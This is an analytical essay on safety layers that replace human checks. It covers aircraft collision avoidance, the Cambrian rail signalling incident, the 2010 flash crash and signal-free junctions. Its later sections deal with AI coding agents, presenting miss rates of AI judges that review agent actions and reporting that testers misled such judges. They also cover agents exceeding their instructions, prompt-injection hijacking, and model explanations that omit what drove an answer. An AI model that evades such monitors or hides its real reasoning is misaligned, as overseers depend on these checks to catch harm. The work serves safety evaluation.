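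In Washington, the aircraft came within seconds of each other in a place where machine coordination was switched off and people had to manage alone. That is a good reason to add machine coordination to a human safeguard that often fails. The investigators also asked for changes to the helicopter route and to air traffic control procedures, so they did not propose to rely on the new equipment alone.

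### When signals move into the cab

Trains offer a closer parallel to removing traffic lights. On an ordinary line, drivers obey coloured signals beside the track. Under the European Rail Traffic Management System, a control centre radios each train a movement authority, or permission to travel along a given stretch of track. A screen in the cab shows the driver this permission and the maximum speed, which the train's equipment enforces.

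The lineside signals then disappear, along with the signs that mark temporary speed limits and the magnets between the rails that trigger a warning in the cab before those limits. The interlocking, now usually a computer, stays. It checks each route a signaller requests against the track layout and every conflicting route, and refuses any that is unsafe. It is roughly equivalent to the conflict monitor for traffic lights, except that it acts before anyone gets permission to move.

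Britain first tried this arrangement on the Cambrian lines in Wales and fully commissioned it in 2011. Automatic speed enforcement improved on signals that a driver could misread. In RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast lines* (2019), the country's chief rail accident inspector called much of the experience positive but said some incidents had been potentially dangerous.

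### The missing speed limits

One of those incidents began just after 11 pm on 19 October 2017, when a train sent a request for a piece of track that it had already released to another. The radio control computer restarted itself, a fail-safe response that happened 10 to 12 times a year. The restart erased the temporary speed limits from its memory, and a second computer should then have sent them back. According to RAIB's official investigation, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), the second computer sent nothing, probably because its database had become corrupted.

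Signallers had to confirm that the limits were back before trains could run again. They compared a printed list with flags on a screen, where green meant that the control computer was applying the limit. The screen was still showing data from before the restart, so every flag was green, and the software enabled the button for resuming service.

The next morning, seven temporary speed limits that gave people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming were missing. Three trains ran without their drivers reporting anything. At about 10:02 am, a fourth went through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h. Someone who could see 170 metres along the track would have had about 8 seconds' warning instead of 20. Nobody was hurt. The driver reported a fault with the display, and staff then discovered that none of the trains was receiving the limits.

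The system had to meet a target of about one dangerous failure in a billion hours, but the computer that stored the speed limits met only a lower standard, so the designers relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. That could work only if the signallers' screen got its data by a separate route, but one part of the program both sent the limits to the control computer and prepared the data for the screen. When that part stopped, the limits disappeared but the screen kept showing them. A single fault had disabled both the safeguard and the check on it, which is known as a common-cause failure.

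Two other parts of the program had watchdogs that would raise an alarm if their links failed, but this part had none. It probably left an error message on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally sat. The flags normally disappeared after a restart and came back one by one, but in this fault they all came back green at once, a clue that nobody had asked the signallers to watch for.

The signallers had a display that anyone could read, but it was wrong. The weekly printed notice of speed limits, which drivers still had to read, was a more useful human safeguard because it did not depend on the computers and drivers could compare it with the cab display. It was still unreliable, since three drivers passed without reporting the difference. RAIB thought that staff's trust in the display might override their memory of the notices.

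### How the fault got through

The designers never wrote down that the screen needed a separate data path, so the programmers probably did not know. The independent safety assessor asked for evidence about the computer and accepted a French railway's review of a related system that was still changing. The French version later moved temporary speed limits to permanent memory, which would have prevented the Welsh incident, but its designers did this because the French signallers had no screen on which to check the limits.

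The supplier could have made the same change in Wales but considered it unnecessary because the signallers were checking. The human check therefore did some harm, because confidence in it delayed a better technical safeguard. Sagan similarly warned that backups can make managers less careful.

RAIB made five recommendations:

- Network Rail, which owns the track, should have a mandatory procedure for overseeing the safety of software it buys.
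- The supplier should review how it designs and checks such software, including whether data paths are separate.
- The industry should collect and share lessons from software failures.
- Staff on the Cambrian lines should preserve data after a failure. In 2017 they had deleted the records that could have confirmed the cause.
- The supplier should make sure by technical means that the correct limits are in place after a restart.

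Until that last change, staff added new checks. At first they entered the limits by hand after each restart and sent a test train to confirm them. Later they forced a second restart, verified the upload using a separate data logger, and checked every day that trains were receiving the limits. The rail regulator's letter *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024) recorded the recommendation for a technical fix as closed in March 2024, more than six years after the incident.

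The interlocking played no part in the failure, because it prevents conflicting routes and has no information about how fast a train should pass a crossing. The lineside signs and magnets had protected against excessive speed, but on the Cambrian lines that protection now depended on data passing through a single program.

### Trading programs on 6 May 2010

Trading programs are a looser comparison because they respond to one another's orders and prices rather than exchanging messages to agree on who does what. They often respond within a fraction of a second and can set off a reaction that none of their owners intended.

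On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with American markets already falling, a fund manager's program began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts, then began selling them and trading them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

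A rule like this can create a feedback loop. If each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times in the next minute, the program will sell another 0.09*m* contracts in response. When *m* is more than about 11, each sale leads to more than one further sale, even if no new investor wants to sell.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the contracts trade, objected that the fund's sales were less than 9% of volume while the program was running. That is true, but 9% was the program's target, so the figure is less informative than the balance of buying and selling. Long-term investors sold about 80,000 contracts net and bought about 50,000 in the 13 minutes to 2:45 pm, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fund's program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales, which is more than the difference between the two totals. Other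 investors might have traded differently without the program, but it was large enough to matter.

### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 pm, a fixed rule in the exchange's system, called stop logic, stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The rule applies when waiting orders would otherwise trigger one another and push the price outside a set range (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade goes through.

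The contract hit its lowest price of the day at that moment. After the pause, buyers returned and the price began to recover. One event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery. But the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on the program stopping. The most likely explanation is that the pause broke the cycle among the fast programs and gave people time to place orders.

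The pause was external to the trading programs and did not depend on identifying which of them was at fault. But it covered only the futures exchange. Many individual shares had no equivalent pause across all the exchanges, and they kept falling. Some traded for a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The next month, regulators approved a common rule, which CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes as a five-minute halt on every US exchange for any share that moves by 10% within five minutes. In 2013 regulators began replacing this rule with price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent average price and halt trading if the price stays at the edge of the band.

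### Do trading halts work?

The results have been mixed. On 24 August 2015, the bands halted trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. They prevented trades at absurd prices, but traders struggled to value a fund when some of its shares were not trading. In March 2020, separate rules halted the entire American stock market for 15 minutes on four days. Trading resumed normally each time, although prices kept falling on some of those days.

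China had a worse experience with market-wide halts, which it introduced in January 2016 with a first threshold of only 5%. The halts closed the market early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule that week. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could trap them.

A halt therefore seems most useful when programs are causing a fall among themselves, and less useful when many people have a reason to sell. Similarly, FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well in the 2010 crash but might be too short if major news were moving the market. The Chinese case also shows that a badly chosen threshold can cause the behaviour it is supposed to contain.

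### What each field removed, kept and added

| Field | Removed or out of use | Kept | Added after an accident or incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, Überlingen | Visual conflict warning, telephone lines and second controller, all for the night | Air traffic control and TCAS | Priority for TCAS over controllers |
| Aircraft, Washington | TCAS climb and descent instructions near the ground | Air traffic control and visual separation | Proposed: earlier alerts, instructions at lower heights and more receivers |
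| Railways | Lineside signals, speed-limit signs and warning magnets | Interlocking, speed enforcement and printed notices | Separate check of the data after a restart, then a technical fix |
| Stock markets | People's approval of each trade | Exchange rules, including the five-second pause | Halts across all exchanges, then price bands |

Only the railways permanently removed a safety layer comparable to traffic lights, and they kept an independent interlocking behind the new displays. Aviation added coordination between machines as an extra layer. The markets gave up human approval of individual trades because it was too slow, and then had to extend their fixed limits.

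Most of the additions are simple enough for their users to remember: follow TCAS, check the speed limits against a separate record, stop trading after a 10% move. Users do not need to understand the more complex system to follow them. Rules about priority worked by removing a choice that people had too little time to make.

An aircraft's last safety layer needs coordination because an aircraft has to keep moving, whereas an exchange can stop trading and a train can usually stop on the track. At a road junction, cars that have not entered can stop, but Dresner and Stone found that those already inside may be safer if they keep going. A fixed rule that holds traffic outside the junction could therefore provide much of the protection, leaving coordination for the few cars that cannot stop.

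These cases come from accident and incident reports, so they show how layers fail but not how often. They leave out the collisions TCAS prevented and the many trains that run safely without lineside signals. Cab signalling remains the best precedent for removing traffic lights, and is encouraging as far as drivers are concerned. But an interlocking can rule out every conflict between routes because trains, unlike cars, stay on fixed tracks. The people at the Cambrian level crossings also relied on a speed limit they could not see, and had no way of knowing it had disappeared.

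## What people outside the system need to see

The data logger that staff added on the Cambrian lines was an independent check, but nobody at the level crossings could read it. Independence stops one fault from disabling everything, and people also need safety layers they can read so that they can protect themselves.

Several groups have to read a junction without joining its radio network:

| Who | What they need to know | What they use today | What would replace it without lights |
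|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Whether traffic will stay stopped until they are across | Walk signal, sometimes with a sound | A push button, or the cars' behaviour |
| Cyclists | Whether crossing traffic has stopped | The same lights as drivers | A device that can reserve a path |
| Human drivers | Whether they may enter | Green, yellow and red | Nothing, unless the city keeps some signal |
| Police | Who broke the rules, and how to take over | The lights and the switches in the cabinet | The manager's records and a new set of controls |
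| Fire crews | Whether other traffic will give way | Siren, flashing lights and road law | A priority message to the manager |
| Investigators | What each vehicle had permission to do | Signal timings, damage and witnesses | Message logs that they can decode |

Dresner and Stone simulated the priority message for emergency vehicles. While an emergency vehicle is approaching, the manager grants reservations only to cars in that vehicle's lane, which clears the queue ahead of it. In the simulation, one in every thousand vehicles was an emergency vehicle, and these had shorter delays than other traffic at every traffic level tested. The message would need protection against drivers who fake it, and a fire engine with a broken radio would have to rely on its siren again.

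### Lights for the remaining human drivers

In its basic form, the reservation method shows human drivers a permanent red light, so anyone who obeyed it would wait forever. Dresner and Stone's hybrid gives them working lights. When an automated car requests a reservation, the manager looks up what colour the light in its lane will be when it arrives:

- If the light will be green, the manager confirms the request.
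- If it will be yellow, the manager rejects it.
- If it will be red, the manager simulates the car's path. It confirms the request only if the path avoids every tile that another car has reserved, or that a car with a green or yellow light might use.

Automated cars can therefore drive through red lights, but not into the path of a person who has a green.

Dresner and Stone used two patterns of lights. When at least 10% of drivers were human, the lights gave green to all lanes of one approach at a time. Average delay fell slightly as the human share dropped from 100% to 50% to 10%. Below 10%, the lights gave green to only one lane at a time, which left more of the junction free for reservations. Delay then dropped sharply, and fell further as the human share went from 5% to 1% to zero.

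Human drivers benefited less. When half the drivers were human, they waited slightly longer than automated cars but no longer than at an ordinary light. When 5% were human and the lights changed lane by lane, they waited much longer than average, and in light traffic they waited longer than at an ordinary light.

Dresner and Stone's formula for waiting at a light shows why. In a 60-second cycle, ignoring yellows and queues, a driver waits about 17 seconds on average if each of four approaches gets a quarter of the cycle. If each of 12 lanes gets a twelfth, the average wait is about 25 seconds. They argue that the benefit to the other 95% of vehicles far outweighs the longer wait, and suggest that lights which respond to waiting human drivers might reduce it. Fewer people would be affected, but they would include those who can't afford a new car.

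The faster pattern greatly reduces delay, but people outside the system can no longer rely on the lights to predict what the cars will do. When a whole approach has green, the only automated cars that can pass a red are those turning right. When only one lane has green, automated cars can cross against red from many directions. A driver waiting at the line still knows not to enter, but a pedestrian who sees red facing the traffic can no longer infer that it will stop. A police officer who sees a car run a red can't tell whether it had permission.

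### Do human drivers make crashes smaller?

In Dresner and Stone's breakdown tests with six lanes each way and no response from the intersection manager, an average of 49.3 cars crashed when 5% of drivers were human, compared with 90.9 when none were. Dresner and Stone suggest this is because the manager has to leave more room for human drivers, and so plans fewer near misses, and because the simulated people don't enter the intersection blindly when the manager signals them to go. The automated cars still entered blindly, and crashes came in waves as the changing lights opened new paths for them into the wreckage.

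Both reasons are plausible, but the runs with human drivers also had only a third as much traffic. About 600 cars arrived in the minute after the breakdown in the fully automated case, and about 200 in the mixed one. Roughly 15% of arriving cars crashed in the automated case and roughly 25% in the mixed one. The experiment therefore can't show that human drivers made the junction safer. Testing that would require running both cases with the same traffic.

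Better signal timing can also reduce delays for a mix of human-driven and automated cars without any car passing a red light. Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025), in *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments*, trained a program to set signal timings and assign traffic to lanes. It had to keep every green light within fixed time limits and leave a minimum clearance time between phases. Its training penalised delay, red-light running, near collisions, and any difference between the waits of human-driven and automated cars. In simulation, average delay was 24.1% lower than with traditional methods. They report a fairness ratio of 1.59 between human-driven and automated cars. If this compares average waits, one group waited 59% longer than the other, even though the program's training penalised unequal waits.

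### Crossing on foot

A red light makes a gap in the traffic long enough for people to cross. Reservations let cars through in a steadier stream, so such gaps become rare. If cars pass at random at an average rate of *q* a second, and a pedestrian needs a gap of *T* seconds, the average wait for one is

(*e*^(*qT*) − 1)/*q* − *T*,

where *e* is about 2.718. The road in the earlier example, with three lanes each way, takes about 17.5 seconds to cross. With one car every ten seconds, counting both directions, the average wait is 30 seconds. With two cars every ten seconds it is nearly two and a half minutes, and with three it is ten minutes. Dresner and Stone's crash tests had about 25 cars every ten seconds on such a road, at which rate a usable gap would practically never occur.

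An island in the middle of the road would help a lot, because people could cross one direction of traffic at a time and would need only half the gap. With three cars every ten seconds, the total wait falls from ten minutes to about 19 seconds. On the busiest road, the wait would still be many hours, so the cars there have to stop.

Automated cars would presumably stop for someone who stepped out, but at a reservation junction a stopped car can block others. When a car leaving the junction reaches the pedestrian crossing, its tail is still on tiles that another car may have reserved next. The manager therefore has to detect the pedestrian, through a button or a camera, before it grants the reservation. It also needs some kind of walk signal to show the pedestrian that the cars will stop.

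Dresner and Stone's formula also gives a rough estimate of how much pedestrians would delay cars. Suppose pedestrians stop all traffic for 17.5 seconds once a minute. A car arriving at random then waits about 2.6 seconds on average, not counting queues. That is seven times the highest average delay they reported for reservations. The junction is also closed to cars 29% of the time. Reservations might still beat ordinary lights, but by much less than the results without pedestrians suggest.

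Blind pedestrians need a way to detect a gap in traffic as well as the gap itself. At an ordinary junction, they can listen for the traffic beside them to start moving and infer that the traffic in front has a red light. They can't do this at a signal-free junction, where cars cross in all directions at once. In 2005 Daniel Ashmead and colleagues compared six blind and six sighted people crossing at a two-lane roundabout without signals in Nashville. The blind pedestrians waited about three times as long as the sighted ones. About 6% of their attempts were dangerous enough for the researchers to intervene, compared with none for the sighted group.

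The sample was small, and the drivers were human. Automated cars might yield more reliably, but a blind person would still need to know that they had yielded. An audible walk signal provides that information without requiring the person to carry anything. A phone app could too, but it would fail if the battery died or the network went down, and a child or visitor might not have it.

### A fourth, white light

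Engineers at North Carolina State University have proposed a signal for streets where people and machines both drive. Niroumand, Hajibabai and Hajbabaie (2022), in *White Phase Intersection Control through Distributed Coordination*, added a white light to the usual three. As Fortune (2024) explains, they want to extend today's signals and not do away with them. It works as follows:

1. Automated cars near the junction exchange messages with one another and with the signal controller.
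2. When enough of them are approaching, they agree on a safe order of crossing and the light turns white.
3. Each human driver follows the car ahead, stopping if it stops and crossing if it crosses. Drivers may not change lanes to pass it.
4. If too many of the approaching cars have human drivers, or one falls too far behind the automated car it is following, the signal returns to green, yellow and red.

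Traffic Technology Today's *In depth analysis the fourth white traffic light concept* adds that the design allows human drivers 1.5 to 2.5 seconds to react. In an earlier version, the signal's computer planned every automated car's movements. The newer version divides that work among the cars, which is faster and should keep traffic moving if they lose contact with the signal. But human drivers see only the lamp, and it may no longer match what the automated cars are doing if they keep coordinating after losing contact with the signal.

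The simulated gains are modest. Cardno (2023), in *Proposed white lights would assist self driving traffic*, reports that delay fell by 3% when 10% of cars were automated and by 10.7% when 30% were. Traffic Technology Today gives the same figure for 10% but reports a 10% reduction when half the cars were automated. The reports might differ because the researchers tested various amounts of traffic, but the discrepancy makes it hard to say how quickly the benefit grows.

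The team added pedestrians in 2024. NC State's *New Traffic Signal Would Improve Travel Time for Both Pedestrians and Vehicles* reports that delay would fall by more than 25% if nearly every car were automated. According to the study's summary, increasing the share of automated cars cut delay by up to 27%, while the white light itself cut it by up to 14.7%. The larger figure mainly measures what automation could do, so a city should weigh the smaller one against the cost of the lamp. Average waits also fell for pedestrians, who kept their own walk signals throughout. Leila Hajibabai, one of the engineers, told Cardno that "A signal is still needed for pedestrians and bicyclists."

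The 2024 model also assumes that the human-driven cars have radios. Their drivers read the white light by eye, but the system plans around the positions their cars report. Old cars are the main reason to have a white light, and those without radios would be harder to plan for.

Cost and confusion are the usual objections. New lamps at every junction would be expensive, so the engineers suggest reprogramming existing ones, perhaps to flash green and yellow. But this would create a new ambiguity, because drivers have learned that a flashing signal means caution or a fault. Unfamiliar signals can be dangerously confusing, even when they use a familiar colour. CBS News' *New kind of traffic signal is confusing Massachusetts drivers* reports a study in which 25% of drivers ran the red light of a pedestrian beacon that is becoming common in the state. Ali Hajbabaie, who leads the North Carolina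 team, expects that educating road users will be the hardest part.

The conflict monitor prevents two crossing movements from having green together, but the white light exists so that crossing movements can run together under the cars' control. The monitor could check that white and green never appeared in a dangerous combination, but not whether the cars had planned a safe crossing while several approaches showed white. The white light would tell drivers that the cars were in control but would not protect them from the cars' mistakes, so it would be legible but not independent.

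In December 2026 the white light is still a proposal. Linternaute's *Ni rouge, ni jaune, ni vert* (2026) reported in October that researchers were still working on it. On 3 December, Johnsen's *Vil innføre nytt trafikklys* (2026) described it as something they want to introduce, citing gains from computer simulation. The team had planned to test it with hand-sized cars, then with people in a driving simulator, then on real roads. NC State has suggested ports for a first trial because they have many commercial vehicles. The driving simulator matters most for legibility, because the traffic simulations assume that people will obey the white light.

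### Displays on driverless cars

If the junction has no lamps, the cars could carry lights instead. In October 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed allowing blue-green lights on vehicles that are driving themselves. *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) explains that the lights would help other motorists identify such vehicles. They could also keep police officers from signalling to an empty driver's seat. But the lights would be optional, according to *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars* (O'Neill, 2026), so people could not assume that a car without one had a driver. The lights also would not show whether the car was about to stop.

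Designers have tried displays that show this with words, symbols or strips of light, to replace eye contact with a driver. Experiments give them limited support. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues at Stanford hid a driver inside a car-seat costume, so that the car looked empty as it drove past pedestrians. Most people crossed without difficulty, but they hesitated when the car moved forward again just as they were about to cross. In 2017, Michael Clamann and colleagues at Duke University tested a van with a display on the front and found that people decided whether to cross mainly by how far away the van was, much as they would with any other vehicle.

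So pedestrians seem to read a car's movement first. On slow streets, a car can show that it is giving way by braking early. Movement is less useful to pedestrians at a signal-free junction, where cars cross without slowing and a person at the kerb can't tell a planned near miss from an imminent crash.

People may also learn to trust a display too much. Anees Ahamed Kaleefathullah and colleagues had people cross in front of simulated cars with displays showing that they were giving way. After many correct messages, some people stepped into the road when the display showed the message but the car didn't slow down. On a road with several lanes, a pedestrian would also have to read a separate display for each car, whereas a walk signal covers every lane.

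### Codes that only the cars can use

Some recent designs make coordination harder for outsiders to read. In *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Lifshits, Bilik and Katz, 2026), a central program receives every car's position and speed and broadcasts the same four numbers, each between −1 and 1, to all the cars. Once a second, each car combines these numbers with its own position and speed to decide whether to speed up or slow down. The cars receive no other information about one another.

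The central program and the cars learned to use the numbers together in 900 practice runs, without anyone defining what the numbers meant. They earned points for crossing and lost many more for collisions. The message stays the same length however many cars there are, which saves radio capacity. The cars also don't have to reveal their positions to one another.

In 100 test runs, three coordinated cars and two that kept a constant speed never collided. Two other learning methods had 35 and 31 collisions. The test is narrower than it seems because the runs came from the same 72 situations used in training, which were 18 situations each rotated to face four directions. A hundred random draws would include only about 54 of the 72. Six runs in 100 ended in a collision when the system coordinated all five cars without further training.

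Lifshits and colleagues also replaced the code to find out how much the cars depended on it. The average score was 56.6 points with the real code, 25.7 with random numbers and −304.7 with four zeros. The penalty for a collision was 300 points, so most runs with zeros probably ended in one. If a receiver filled in zeros for a lost message, the cars could therefore collide, whereas under Dresner and Stone's protocol a car without a message waits. The fairly good score with random numbers is puzzling, and suggests that the cars could often cross without much information from the code.

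The researchers could partly interpret the numbers afterwards. They reduced the four numbers to two, which kept 76% of the variation, and plotted them. Moments when two cars were within five metres fell in a different region of the plot from safer moments. An investigator could perhaps use such a plot to tell that the system had detected danger, but not which car was supposed to give way.

LIDSA, the language-model system described earlier, gives its orders as "clear", "yield" and "share". An engineer can read these in a log, and any maker could program a car to follow them. A learned code has neither advantage. A car that learned with one central program would probably misread another's numbers, and retraining could change what they mean. Lifshits and colleagues say that rule-based safety layers, among other aids, may be unavailable in practice, and they present their method's independence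 from such aids as a strength. But at a real junction, a separate rule layer is more necessary when nobody can read the code.

### Can an explanation replace a sign?

A language model can also give reasons for its decisions in plain English. These could help an investigator if they are the real reasons.

Researchers have tested whether a model's explanation reveals what influenced its answer. They add something to the prompt that changes the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, but of 426 explanations for answers that followed the pattern, only one mentioned it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models that write out their reasoning before answering. When a hint added to the question changed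 the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

These percentages may not apply to today's models, which are much more capable. But the experiments still show that a convincing explanation can leave out the factor that determined the decision, and that reading the explanation won't reveal the omission. Lakas and colleagues measured how often their chosen model reasoned correctly, not whether its stated reasons drove the decision. That would take a further test, such as changing only the fact that the model cites and seeing whether the decision changes too.

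People give unreliable reasons too, but roads still work because nobody at a junction depends on them. A red light shows everyone at once that one stream of traffic must stop, and people can act on that within a second. Even a true explanation of why they must stop would come too late and reach too few people to do this. Similarly, the reasons a company's buying agent gives may help an auditor, but a supplier who wants to know whether an order is binding needs a rule, such as requiring a manager's signature above a certain sum.

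LIDSA's three roles are more like a sign than its reasons are, because the cars' speeds are calculated from the roles. A city could display each approach's role on a lamp so that people could see an order the cars are following, but the lamp would repeat the program's mistakes.

Each car could instead be required to check with its own camera that its approach did not show red before it entered, whatever permission it had received by radio. If the lamp and the radio disagreed, the car would stop, and it would treat a dark lamp as a stop sign. A conflict monitor could then guard the lamps as it does now, and pedestrians and human drivers would see the same signal that the automated cars had to obey. Cars could no longer cross against a red, so reservations would save less time at the junction.

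## Measurements on AI agents and their safeguards

Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, have moved further than cars toward replacing human checks. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting an AI judge approve actions that previously needed a person's approval. The companies have published figures on what people and AI judges catch, and other researchers have measured whether different safeguards miss the same actions.

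### How people answer approval requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve requests without reading them, because a careful reader would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI judge approves 99.1% of real requests.

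In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's AI judge blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

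From the published counts, one can work out how often both layers failed:

| | AI judge blocked the command | AI judge allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The judge caught 89.0% of the commands and let 116 through. Adding a tester's check would have stopped only six of those, raising the share caught to 89.6%. If the testers and the judge had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. So the testers were a weak layer, and they tended to miss the same commands as the judge.

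Anthropic sells the product that did better. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so a developer guarding a live database would probably refuse requests more often. But real users also face dozens or hundreds of requests a day, so their attention probably declines in the same way.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the AI judge. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes, so the riskiest work may have been in the manual group.

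### Fixed limits that people switch off

OpenAI's Codex agent works inside a sandbox, a fixed boundary that by default limits which files it can change and blocks network access. Trębacz and colleagues describe a sample of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 needed permission to go outside it. An AI judge approved 713 of those and refused seven. If it was right each time, a person answering the same requests would have been interrupted about 100 times for every action worth stopping.

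People avoid such interruptions by weakening the safeguard. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written standing permissions for some commands. Many of these permissions covered anything run through Python, a general programming language, which in practice allows almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. According to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study, new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience. In a post about AI code review, OpenAI warned that a system that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome will be bypassed". FHWA similarly warns that needless traffic signals breed disobedience.

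This is a good case for replacing routine human approval. A person who approves nearly everything adds delay but little protection, and may turn off the other safeguards to avoid the requests.

### How the AI judge works and what it misses

Anthropic describes the following sequence for each action:

1. A fixed list lets through tools that can't change anything, such as reading a file.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them in the project's version history.
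3. Everything else goes to the AI judge. It receives the user's messages and the proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision.
4. A quick first pass leans towards blocking. A slower second pass re-examines whatever the first one flagged. Together they block 0.4% of harmless actions, compared with 8.5% for the first pass alone.
5. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring in a person.

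The second pass reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the miss rate was 6.6% after the first pass and 17% after both. With so few cases, the true rate after both passes could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly decided the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the judge might take this as permission to overwrite their history. Anthropic has not found a change to the judge's instructions that fixes this without drawbacks that outweigh the benefit.

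| What the AI judge had to catch | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Anthropic: dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% |
| Anthropic: attacks written by a safety company, after improvements | 7% |
| Anthropic: artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| OpenAI: artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
| OpenAI: artificial cases of planted instructions hijacking the agent | 0.7% |

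The tests differ too much to rank the companies. Even the lowest figure is 70 times the one-in-10,000 miss rate of the imaginary monitor in the earlier example. Trębacz and colleagues say their judge "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", meaning it can weigh circumstances but gives no guarantee. Their testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

Both companies also kept fixed limits. OpenAI's user guide, *Auto-review*, calls the judge "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and the sandbox stays in place. Anthropic still applies users' own rules before the judge reviews an action, except for permissions so broad that they would let dangerous commands bypass it. Anthropic has also named actions that the judge should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company, but this prohibition is not an independent layer because the judge itself has to recognise those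 actions.

### Do rules and AI judges miss the same actions?

A second safeguard helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this on 1,119 written examples of agent actions. A safeguard should block 560 of them, allow 379 and give a warning for the rest. Yang tested a layer of 174 fixed rules, each of which looks for a pattern in the text of an action, and four AI judges. The judges were an OpenAI model and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Before showing the examples to the judges, Yang removed their human-written descriptions because they often named the threat.

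| Pair of layers | Miss rate of each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Of the 59 dangerous actions that Opus missed, Haiku also missed 29, or about half. The rules missed seven, or 12%, which is close to their usual rate. The multiplication argument therefore held well for the rules combined with one judge, but failed for two judges, much as it did for Knight and Leveson's programs.

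Yang expresses the result as a number of equivalent layers. If *n* independent layers each miss a share *g* of dangerous actions, they all miss the same action with probability *gⁿ*. Yang takes the measured joint miss rate and solves for *n*:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*),

where ln is the natural logarithm and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For two layers, that is the square root of their product.

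For Haiku and Opus, *g* is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052. Their logarithms are −2.25 and −2.96, so *n* is 2.96/2.25, or 1.32. The second judge was worth about a third of an extra layer. For the rules and Opus, *g* is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 0.119, and the joint miss rate is 0.0125. Their logarithms are −2.13 and −4.38, so *n* is 2.06, and the rules were worth a full extra layer.

The other pairs followed the same pattern. Any two of the four judges counted as 1.21 to 1.57 layers, while the rules paired with any one judge counted as 1.80 to 2.13. Using a judge from another company hardly helped. Pairing a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with any of the other judges gave 1.31 to 1.43 layers.

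A layer's miss rate on its own poorly predicted how much it added to the other layers. Yang added rules about cloud services to the rule layer, which cut that layer's misses by a fifth. But the new rules caught nothing new when the layer ran behind any three of the judges, because the judges already blocked almost everything those rules did.

Yang also had to decide how to count actions that a judge refers to a person. OpenAI's model referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if the person stops all 47 and 9.8% if the person stops none. Assuming the lower figure would be optimistic, given how Anthropic's testers behaved. The gap between rules and judges remained under both ways of counting.

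### What Yang's measurements leave open

The rule layer comes from Yang's earlier project. Yang had tuned it on one of the three sets of examples and patched it after tests on another. The third set involves cloud accounts, databases and other areas that Yang had not written the rules for. The rules alone missed 46 of the 87 dangerous actions in that set, or 52.9%. Adding any one judge cut the misses to three or fewer. A company that kept the rules and removed the judge would be badly exposed to dangerous actions its rules did not cover.

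Every layer missed more than half of the risky commands in a collection from another research team. On these commands, the misses of the rules and a judge were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. Even very different layers fail together when cases are hard for all of them, as Littlewood and Strigini's argument implies.

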